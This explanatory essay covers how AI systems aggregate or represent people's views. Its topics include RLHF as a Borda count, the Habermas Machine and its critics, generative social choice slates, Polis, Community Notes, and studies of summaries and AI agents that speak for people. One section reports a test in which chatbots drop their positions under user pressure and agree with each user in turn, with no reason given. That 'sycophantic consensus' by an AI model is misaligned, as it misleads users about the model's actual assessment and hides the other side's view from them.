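Developers pay most of the annotators to compare answers, and sometimes the annotators also choose the questions. Procaccia and colleagues note that in Anthropic's 2022 work, crowdworkers wrote the prompts and could talk to the model about anything they liked. Topics that didn't interest them would rarely appear in the data, and the reward model would have to extrapolate people's preferences on those topics from their preferences on others.

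Even if training treats these annotators equally, it can give some groups less weight than their share of the public. Suppose one student in five is poor, but only one annotator in twenty is. With the other numbers unchanged, the grant answer would win about 41% of comparisons instead of 50%, and RLHF would train the chatbot to avoid it. The loss also counts each comparison equally, so an annotator who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who judges 100.

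A representative sample of users would fix part of this. But it would still give the student who needs the grant the same weight as a student who finds it mildly boring, and some of the people an answer affects may not be users. In the dispute over the voting age, 16-year-olds have the most obvious stake, and they are probably too young for most paid annotation work.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, as it did the teacher and the accountant. An annotator who wants to stop the chatbot from mentioning the grant could mark every answer that mentions it as worse than the other answer, even when the other answer is nonsense.

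*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine people's preferences by pooling everyone's feedback anonymously. Each group's weight then depends on who happened to sign up for the work. Recording who gave each answer would let a developer give underrepresented groups more weight, but the developer would have to decide openly how much weight each group should get.

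### How much of a current chatbot this explains

The Borda theorem describes one idealised step in a longer process. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that RLHF differs from the settings voting theorists study, which affects how their results apply. Voters in an election usually choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has to answer requests that no annotator saw.

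*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational alignment technique and reports that all the leading laboratories use it, but developers also use other methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later development of direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues it has the same distortion as RLHF. Constitutional AI changes more, because an AI uses written principles to supply some of the feedback that people would otherwise give.

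We therefore can't conclude from a current chatbot's bland draft about the voting age that the Borda count produced it. The draft might owe more to a written principle about treating political topics even-handedly. Such principles don't remove the problem of combining preferences because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose among the principles that people favour. If an AI then compares the drafts and a developer trains a reward model on its choices, the Borda theorem still applies, but the reward model now combines the AI's preferences.

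## Should the AI seek agreement or keep disagreement visible?

The rules for picking a group statement, whether they add up scores or count rankings, assume that a good statement is one people approve of. Suppose the five people who disagree about the voting age argue for an hour and reach no shared position, but understand much better why they disagree. By the Habermas Machine's main measures, the discussion achieved nothing, but many political theorists would consider it worthwhile.

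In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers (2026) argues that the machine's designers built it to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked. Choosing that goal "settles in advance what democracy exists to hold open". Wichers follows Berlin in thinking that some values will always conflict, so politics can only manage those conflicts openly. On this view, a good democracy lets people lose without silencing them. Opposition parties, courts and second chambers let the losers challenge a decision and perhaps reverse it, whereas people who lose under an algorithm have no such standing.

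Sætra (2024), in *Computation and Deliberation*, worries that the experiments measured whether people endorsed the AI's statements but not whether they came to respect or trust one another. Sætra thinks friction between people is much of what makes deliberation useful, because an angry reply can reveal what somebody cares about. Participants also found the AI's statements less biased than those of human mediators, which could make them less inclined to question the wording and turn the AI into "a consensus machine".

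Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, defend seeking agreement because people need it to act together. The five people might all want better teaching about politics, and a school could start on that next term while they keep arguing about the voting age. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that wide participation, political equality and serious discussion tend to undermine one another, and that an AI mediator might ease this conflict by including people who would never attend a meeting.

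This defence works for the teaching but not for the voting age, because people can act together without agreeing. Parliament sets the age by majority vote, and the losing side obeys the law while campaigning against it. Wichers's objection also has a limit, because somebody must choose the goal of a system designed to display disagreement too. It matters more whether users know a system's goal and can reject it.

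### What Habermas meant by agreement

Tessler and colleagues say they named their system after Habermas because he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, calls this a misunderstanding. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, while somebody who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically, even if they use arguments. Being open to agreement doesn't guarantee reaching it, and in a 2022 article Habermas described consensus as "unattainable".

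Palomo Hernández takes two further requirements from Habermas's theory. Any result must stay open to challenge, since it may be wrong, and people must be free to question everything, including the procedure itself. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine does badly on both. Participants never answer one another, and the procedure can't end with the finding that their positions are irreconcilable. Participants also didn't choose the topics, since the designers and their language model supplied the questions. Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

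*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) also compares the machine with Habermas's theory. Volpe thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whom it includes morally and what idea of rationality it assumes. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas himself told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

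The designers can reply that participants' critiques gave minorities extra influence on average. They also wrote that several views may persist after deliberation. The machine therefore lets participants express dissent, but it uses their critiques only to write the next draft. If the accountant complains that the referendum is missing and the revised statement still omits it, readers of that statement won't know that anyone complained.

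Much of this would be easy to fix. The ballot could include "none of these", and the group could publish the level of support for the statement and any remaining objections below it, as some courts publish dissenting judgments. These changes would address the complaint that the procedure always produces a winner, but not the complaint that the five people never speak to each other.

### Mouffe's case for lasting conflict

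The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects even the hope of agreement under ideal conditions. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she describes two rival views of democracy. In the "aggregative" view, which she traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, people have fixed interests and parties compete for their votes. In the deliberative view, free and equal citizens reason together until they reach a consensus with moral force, which is supposed to be more than a compromise between interests.

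Mouffe agrees with the deliberative theorists that the aggregative view of politics leaves out too much. But she thinks both approaches treat politics as a rational exercise and neglect passions and group loyalties. In her view, antagonism is permanent, and no consensus could be both fully rational and fully inclusive.

Mouffe therefore wants democracies to change the form that conflict takes. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas people fight hard but whose right to defend those ideas they never question. She calls a contest between adversaries "agonistic". It rests on a "conflictual consensus", and people who reject that consensus can't take part. So her democracy still needs some agreement, and somebody has to decide its limits.

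The Habermas Machine resembles both views of democracy that Mouffe criticises, because it counts predicted preferences and presents the winning statement as common ground. The accountant's suspicion of Labour is partly a matter of party loyalty. A mediator looking for wording that everyone can accept will tend to leave out that loyalty, which for Mouffe is what makes the disagreement political.

Defenders of a mediator can reply that a group statement needn't end a conflict, since neighbours can agree on where to put the bins and remain opponents on everything else. This is a good reply when the statement has a narrow practical purpose. The critique stage is a weaker reply to Mouffe, because participants send their objections to a language model rather than an adversary who has to respond in public. Her theory is also hard to turn into a design because it has no measure of how much conflict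 is healthy.

### Several statements instead of one

A system can produce several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a slate of statements, each representing a similar number of people. The statements may contradict one another.

The method uses a language model for two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly one person would rate a given statement.
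- A generative query takes a set of people and a number *r*, and writes the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. If *r* is 1, the statement only has to delight one person. If *r* is the size of the whole set, it has to suit even the person who likes it least.

Suppose there are *n* people and *k* places on the slate. In each round, the method uses a generative query to search for a statement that *n/k* of the remaining people would rate highly. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the *n/k* people who like it best, and repeats with everyone else.

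Fish and colleagues prove that, if the queries are perfect, the slate meets a standard they call balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching each person to one statement, with *n/k* people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if:

1. it contains at least *n/k* people;
2. some possible statement would get a rating of at least θ from every member; and
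3. every member's own matched statement gets a rating below θ from them.

The proof starts with the first member of such a group that the method set aside. The whole group was still waiting at that point, so there was a statement that at least *n/k* people would rate θ or higher. A perfect generative query would have found a statement at least as good, and the first member would have rated it at least θ. So the group can't have a justified complaint.

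With five people and a slate of two statements, a group needs three members to have a justified complaint. Three of the five gave a score of 10 to draft A, which would lower the age to 16. They gave the vague draft B a 5 and its clumsier copy C a 4, so they would have a justified complaint if the slate contained only B and C. The method would put A on the slate first, then write a statement for the teacher and the accountant, perhaps that the age should stay at 18 unless a referendum approves a change. Readers of the two statements would learn that the group is split over the age, which they couldn't tell from draft B.

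Fish and colleagues deliberately entitle each person to one statement that captures their whole view. They argue that if every statement could represent each person a little, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive statements.

An August 2024 trial applied the method to American opinions about abortion. A sample of 100 US residents answered questions at length, and the system, using GPT-4o, reduced their answers to five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship and proposed reducing it by means other than the law.

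A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their statement captured their view "exceptionally", 30 said "excellently", and only one chose a rating below "well".

A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five statements in one go. With those statements, 78 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, compared with 84 for the more complex method. Much of the success probably came from simply allowing five statements.

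The researchers looked for complaints about each slate, using the other slate's statements as alternatives, and the elaborate method did better. The largest group with a complaint had five members for its slate and nine for the simple method's. Neither group reached the 20 needed to break the standard, but a test with so few alternatives can't show that a slate meets it. The five people all gave the top rating to a statement in favour of criminalising abortion in every case. The standard doesn't guarantee a group that small one of the slate's five places.

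The proof also depends on the quality of the queries. GPT-4o's predictions on the first sample were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. The model was also poor at working out which people might agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster. As a safeguard for important decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a justified complaint.

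### Giving each group its share of the words

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replace the fixed number of statements in a slate with a limit on total words. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, a slate with one short statement for each side would make the split look even. Under the word limit, the statements for the nine get nine-tenths of the words. The limit also helps small groups, since a tenth of the participants can claim 16 words of a 160-word slate, however few statements it contains.

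The extension also allows for a model that makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points, and the statements it writes may fall short of the desired rating by up to δ points, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ points. With β at 1 and δ at 0, a group that deserved a statement rated 6 is guaranteed only that at least one member gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method could avoid this loss in the worst case. Other errors, such as writing statements with too few supporters, increase the size a group needs to qualify for the guarantee.

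They tested a working version on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving their city. Its slates had the highest average score on all four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 6. Its Bowling Green slate scored 3.54, against 3.06 for GPT-4o given all the comments in a single prompt. But no reviewer or resident rated the slates. GPT-4o wrote the statements and also scored them, using a different and more expensive prompting method. The abortion pilot is therefore better evidence that people recognise themselves in a slate.

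### Statements that cross the usual divide

On Polis, an online platform that governments have used in Taiwan and Australia, participants write the statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Software then places people who vote alike near one another and divides them into opinion groups, without anyone having to declare a party or an ideology.

To find statements with support across groups, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A statement that all 900 people in the first group but only 10 in the second accept has 91% support overall, but its product is 1 × 0.1, or 0.1. A statement that 70% of each group accepts has 70% support overall, but its product is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so it ranks higher. (The real formula includes a small correction for groups with few votes.) This is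 like the Nash product with groups in place of people, so a large majority can't outvote a small group.

Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on the social network X, has a similar aim. Contributors write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. At its core is a model that explains each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

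The model learns all these numbers from the ratings. Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1, those on the other have −1, and the average rating is 0.5. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains the whole difference and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both sides rate it 1, viewpoint can't explain the praise, so its helpfulness is 0.5. X displays notes whose helpfulness is high enough. (The real model also pulls these numbers towards zero, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.)

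Neither system has to find agreement. If no statement appeals to both sides, Polis can show that the groups are far apart. Community Notes shows no note in that case, so a misleading post about a divisive subject may stay up on X without any context.

Wichers argues that highlighting cross-group support still lets divisive views fade into the background. This criticism is fair if a report lists only the shared statements. But a council could also use the same votes to identify the statements that set each group apart, and print both lists. Boehmer and colleagues describe Polis reports as highlighting participants' different viewpoints.

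The way the software decides who "usually disagrees" is harder to fix. If the people who want a referendum on the voting age otherwise vote like everyone else, the software won't put them in a group of their own, and so the product will give them no special protection, however strongly they feel.

### Reporting that the sides did not converge

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for policymakers, designed around needs that United Nations officials and others described. Language models play the people a policy would affect and debate it, and failure to agree is one of the system's official results.

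The system creates characters, each with a social background and a set of values. They make proposals, and anyone who objects to an argument has to quote it. If nobody answers an objection, it stands. The system records the debate as a network of arguments and checks which proposals survive. It then reports each side's reasons and judges the proposals by several standards, such as different ethical traditions or the UN's development goals. When the characters don't agree, policymakers can see what divides them.

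For a policymaker, an explained disagreement could be more useful than a bland compromise. A minister considering votes at 16 would want to know whether opponents object to the age itself or to the lack of a referendum, because only the second group might change its mind if the government held one. But Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no results showing that the debates match those of real people, and they warn against treating these debates as a consultation. They also note that later stages can't restore a voice missing from the original list of characters.

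Simulated groups may not disagree as people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models replay real discussions. On a logic puzzle with a correct answer, the simulated groups agreed more than the people had. In a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, they agreed less, and the models moved less from their assigned opinions than the people had from their own. The classroom comparison involved only 20 people, so it is weak evidence. Still, a deadlock in a KITA AI debate may result from a real conflict of values or just from a model's failure to move from its assigned opinion.

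### Helping people think before they argue

An AI can also leave the discussion to people and help them prepare for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to qualify for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

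Before the discussion, the participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI. A control group watched an unrelated video.

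The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which measures qualities including how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

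The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. In groups without opposing views, the three preparations gave similar results. Just after the exercise, chatbot users also reported slightly more empathy for opponents than people who had reflected in writing. Those who had reflected in writing held slightly more extreme positions than the video group, perhaps because they had persuaded themselves during the seven minutes of writing.

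Opinions moved closer together during the discussions even though the chatbot proposed no common ground. On a seven-point scale, the distance between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had used the chatbot, 0.45 in those that had written and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. By the end, individuals' opinions had changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, but chatbot users had made more of their changes before the discussion. An AI may therefore not need to aim for agreement to help people reach it.

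One reason for caution is that an open model called Gemma both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the style of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. The researchers compared these scores with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable. The index also awards points for trying to build consensus, so a critic like Mouffe could object to the measure itself. Finally, everyone in a chatbot group had used the chatbot, whereas many people at a public meeting would skip it.

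### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

Li and colleagues stress that they designed their chatbot to ask questions, whereas ordinary commercial chatbots are built to answer them. An ordinary chatbot might prepare people much less well. Suppose the shop assistant tells one that denying workers the vote is unfair, and the accountant tells it that Labour is rigging the rules. If it agrees with both, each user will have met only their own views, even though the two conversations together cover a wide range.

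Developers often judge whether a model is pluralist by looking at its answers as a whole, for example by checking that they cover the reasonable views or match the spread of opinion in a population. A model could pass such a test by flattering each user in turn, which Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) call "sycophantic consensus" in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. Preference training encourages such flattery, because annotators often like answers that agree with them.

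The proposed alternative has three parts. A model should say when a view is only one among several, point out where the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value it had overlooked. Multiplying these parts gives a score from 0 to 1 for how a model responds to pressure, so a model that leaves out either of the first two gets 0 for that reply.

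They tried it on 198 short conversations they wrote themselves. In one, the user calls compulsory voting authoritarian and asks the chatbot to confirm this, then tells it to stop giving both sides and just agree. In all the conversations, the user's second message contained no new evidence or argument.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
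| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best on questions with a factual answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and worst on personal relationships. If this pattern holds more widely, a chatbot is least likely to stand firm on questions of value, where people preparing for a discussion most need to hear the other side.

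Vishwarupe and colleagues present the test as an illustration, and it probably makes the models look worse than they are. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be sensible, although the users gave no new reasons and the models therefore had few good grounds for changing their answers. Coders also had to count unclear cases as giving in, so the true share may be lower than the table's figure. The test covers only two models, one of them a version from May 2024. It shows that a model can look pluralist overall and still give in to individual users, but not how often current chatbots do so in ordinary use.

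Deciding what counts as a good reason is also difficult. The coding rules favour evidence and explicit argument, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the rules could undervalue people who reason from experience or tradition. They suggest using coders with different outlooks and reporting how much the coders' scores differ.

### A decision or a map

Whether an AI should seek agreement depends mostly on how people will use its output. If a group has to act on one text, such as a residents' letter to a landlord, an AI mediator is useful because a set of conflicting statements can't serve as the letter. It is most useful when the residents would rather compromise than send nothing. If they are free to send nothing, the ballot should include that option.

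If somebody else will decide, a map of opinion is usually better than a single agreed text. A government consulting on the voting age needs to know what people want, how many want it and why. An agreed text would hide much of that, and ministers could quote it as public support for a choice the public never made. A slate is useful when readers want complete positions in proportion to their support, and Polis when they also want to see what the groups share. KITA AI could help officials think of objections before they consult anyone, but it can't show how many people hold each one.

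Wichers gives an example of a map that informed a political choice. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals to voters, and collected more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a sizeable minority of voters doubted the cut was wise. Team Mirai chose to represent that minority and won 11 seats. The party, rather than the chatbot, took a side on the tax, and people who disagreed could vote against it.

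Some decisions require both an account of people's differing views and a choice. A slate could inform Parliament's vote on the voting age without replacing it. If the five people wanted to write to their MP together, they could ask for better teaching about politics, then report that they had split three to two on the voting age, giving each side's reasons in its own words.

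## Does the result represent everyone who took part?

Five people can read a letter to their MP and check that it fairly reports how they are divided. When thousands of people answer a public consultation, hardly anyone reads all the answers, so a summary may leave out a view without anyone noticing.

### Asking people whether a summary covers their view

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure such omissions. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and another 4,500 people judged them. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

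- representativeness: how well it reflects the judge's own perspective
- informativeness: how much useful information it gives
- neutrality: whether it presents a balanced view
- policy approval: whether the judge would want policymakers to use it

Only representativeness depends directly on whether the summary includes the judge's own view. A summary could easily seem informative and balanced to someone who doesn't know what it left out.

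Paying people to judge every summary is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Zhu and colleagues found that the models' ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation no higher than 0.4 on any measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A small model they trained on the human ratings averaged about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best ordinary model. A correlation of 0.48 still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

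The team used this trained judge to compare 18 summarising models. The models' average scores, converted back to the five-point scale, ranged from 3.4 to 4.0. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then stopped improving.

To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the others, and changing to a better model would not have closed the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the judges' scale, and about 0.02 for AI.

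People don't always know whether they are outnumbered. Someone may feel alone in their town but share a view with half the country, and someone whose friends all agree with them may not realise how rare their view is. A council can find rare views by counting, but it has to ask people whether they feel outnumbered. The study's minority scores also came from the trained judge, not from the people themselves. If that judge is less accurate at detecting unusual opinions in a summary, part of the gap could be due to the judge's error.

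Zhu and colleagues also warn that the order of the opinions can bias a summary, but their own results don't support this. Better evidence on order comes from parliamentary debates.

### Who disappears from a debate

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament. They chose debates from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped providing official translations of its transcripts.

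The researchers needed a new test because the usual ones compare whole texts and can miss who said what. In their example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that swaps John's and Paul's positions scores 0.72 on a standard measure of similar meaning, while an accurate paraphrase scores 0.62. The researchers gave each summary to another language model, asked it what a particular speaker had argued, and compared the answer with the original speech. On this test, the swapped summary scores 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three experts checked a sample of the second model's answers and found 96% accurate.

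The curves that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to their results imply these scores for speakers at different points in a debate:

| | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and entirely ignored many in the middle. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce the bias, and it lowered GPT-5's scores.

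Summarising in stages did help. The model first fills in the same form for every speech, recording its issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then summarises all the positions together, all the arguments together, and so on, and combines these summaries into a final text. With Claude Sonnet 4, this improved how well the middle speakers were represented, partly by giving the first speakers less weight. That is probably fair, since nobody should get more attention for having spoken early.

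Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles also fared worse. The researchers used the number of articles as a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had learned from. The gap appeared even when the models worked from the official English translations. Those translations may have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. But the software that compared the texts also works less well in those languages, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the summaries. The gap was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

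Reducing the order bias exposed a political difference. Phi-4's one-step summaries left out too many speakers to show any pattern between parties. When it worked in stages, its summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said than of what others said, and the Claude models' summaries had a similar tilt. Other parties were underrepresented mainly because the summaries omitted their points, not because they distorted them. The analysis adjusted for when people spoke, but not for the length of their speeches or how concrete their proposals were, so the difference may come partly from how members of different parties speak.

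### How a view can vanish without political intent

Suppose 9,000 people respond to a consultation on whether the voting age is fair, and 40 of them ask for a referendum. If a 500-word summary gave each view space in proportion to its support, the request for a referendum would get about two words. A summary this short has to leave something out, and rare views are the easiest to omit.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that problems arise when a model must combine opinions and write fluent prose in the same step. The prose is coherent even when the opinions conflict, so readers see agreement that doesn't exist. Many summarisers also treat an opinion's frequency as a sign of its importance, which favours the majority.

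Their remedy separates the two jobs. Working with film reviews, they had one model record each critic's verdict on features such as the plot and script. A formula combined the verdicts, and a language model wrote up the result. Some strong models, including GPT-5, already handled disagreement reasonably well in one step, and weaker models did about as well with the separate formula.

But a formula can favour the majority too. This one picks the overall verdict that disagrees least with the critics as a group. If seven of ten critics like a script and three don't, the verdict is "good", because that contradicts three critics rather than seven. A developer can at least see this rule and change it, which is much harder when the rule is hidden in the way a model writes.

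Position in the input matters as well. In Ma (2025), *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote neutral overviews of three news articles about abortion: one in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Across 40 such sets, each tested in every possible order, the overview was closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was medium-sized for the neutral articles and those in favour, and smaller for those against, but it appeared clearly on only one of three measures. Still, a council that feeds in responses by date could give an advantage to a campaign group that submits early. The council could easily check for this by shuffling the responses and summarising them several times.

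This position bias may be shrinking. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it was much weaker in the largest models than in small ones, and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering. But the study used questions with a correct answer, and finding one fact among 20 documents is easier than weighing 20 opinions fairly. Some large models also remained sensitive to order in languages other than English.

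Even a system that counts carefully can miss a view that people phrase in unusual ways. The 40 people might write "ask us first", "put it to the country" or "nobody voted for this". Software that groups responses by similar wording could record three tiny themes instead of one larger one, and then drop all three. A campaign that gives its supporters a template avoids this, so organised groups may be better represented than people who write in their own words.

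Participants who read the summary can at least object if it misrepresents them. In the Habermas Machine, participants' critiques gave minorities more than their proportional weight on average. Most consultation summaries, however, are never sent back to the people who wrote in.

### When an AI speaks for someone who isn't there

People may never read what an AI representative says on their behalf. On Habermolt, agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked alone from a stored memory of their user than when they wrote after an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues treat variety among the opinions as a rough sign that agents are representing their users faithfully.

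Two further results make this more worrying. Agents that people ran on outside software, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as Habermolt's own agents did, which suggests that the sameness is not a quirk of one model. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Variety is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because agents could differ from one another and all be wrong about their users, but a user can't assume that telling an agent more will make it more faithful.

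Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future but not the opinions it has already submitted. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until that agent next checks in, so the group's result can briefly include preferences that neither the user nor the agent has formed.

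Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods. They report a trade-off between statements that agents would recognise as their own and statements specific enough for a policymaker to use. The size of this trade-off depends heavily on which AI model judges the statements, and the researchers did not ask the users themselves. One method simply asked a language model for a specific statement. Judging on the agents' behalf, a GPT model preferred the result to an ordinary summary for 26% of the agents for whom it gave a consistent verdict. A Claude model did so for 87%.

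In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) began with simulated people, then consulted the real people being represented. In their system, an agent interviews one person about a policy and then argues on that person's behalf in a group of five agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI redrafts the policy after every round.

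The first groups wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and the simulated people were easy to please. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. The researchers therefore had groups divide a budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another.

They measured fidelity by comparing the budget a person wanted with the group's final budget:

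similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

Suppose someone wants to split a privacy budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences add up to 40, and the similarity is 100 minus half of that, or 80%. An equal split can therefore score well even if no one's agent achieved much. A more useful test compares the result with budgets from groups in which the person had no agent. In 6,000 discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, having an agent raised the similarity between the final budget and what the person wanted by about six points, from 68.8% to 75.0%.

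An agent's manner could add a surprisingly large part of that. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so writing 100 words instead of 5 would add about 3.4. Making an agent as uncooperative as possible, rather than as cooperative as possible, added about 3.1. Stating preferred percentages added 2.5, but exaggerating them added nothing more. Speaking last in each round instead of first added 1.8. When the researchers mixed models from different companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might get more than an equal say.

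The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. When people compared all three, their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

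Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire given after each process. On the direct comparison, agents closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but how accurate they thought their agents were explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Stating a person's view accurately is evidently not enough if the agent gives way too easily, and people with more assertive agents liked the process better. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

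Each group contained only one real person, so the experiment can't show whether agents treat several people fairly when their interests conflict. Participants talked with machines even in the "direct" discussion. They split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

An AI can also speak for a group without interviewing anyone in it. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Among real commenters, industry writes mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. In the AI's comments, 60% of claims were procedural, compared with 16% in people's comments, and only 0.8% drew on experience. A regulator who relied on such comments to learn what absent workers think would read a lot about procedure and almost nothing about what had happened to those workers on the job.

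## Whose worldview do language models carry?

An AI that drafts a statement about the voting age has to choose words, examples and an order of arguments that none of the five people gave it. Its choices will probably stay close to its default response, which is what it says on a contested question when nobody has told it which stance to take. If a model's default responses lean one way, its drafts may too.

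### How an outlook gets into a model

A model's outlook can come from the texts it was trained on, the annotators who judged its answers, the principles its developer wrote down, the product its developer wanted to sell, or the law. Designers deliberately choose only some of these.

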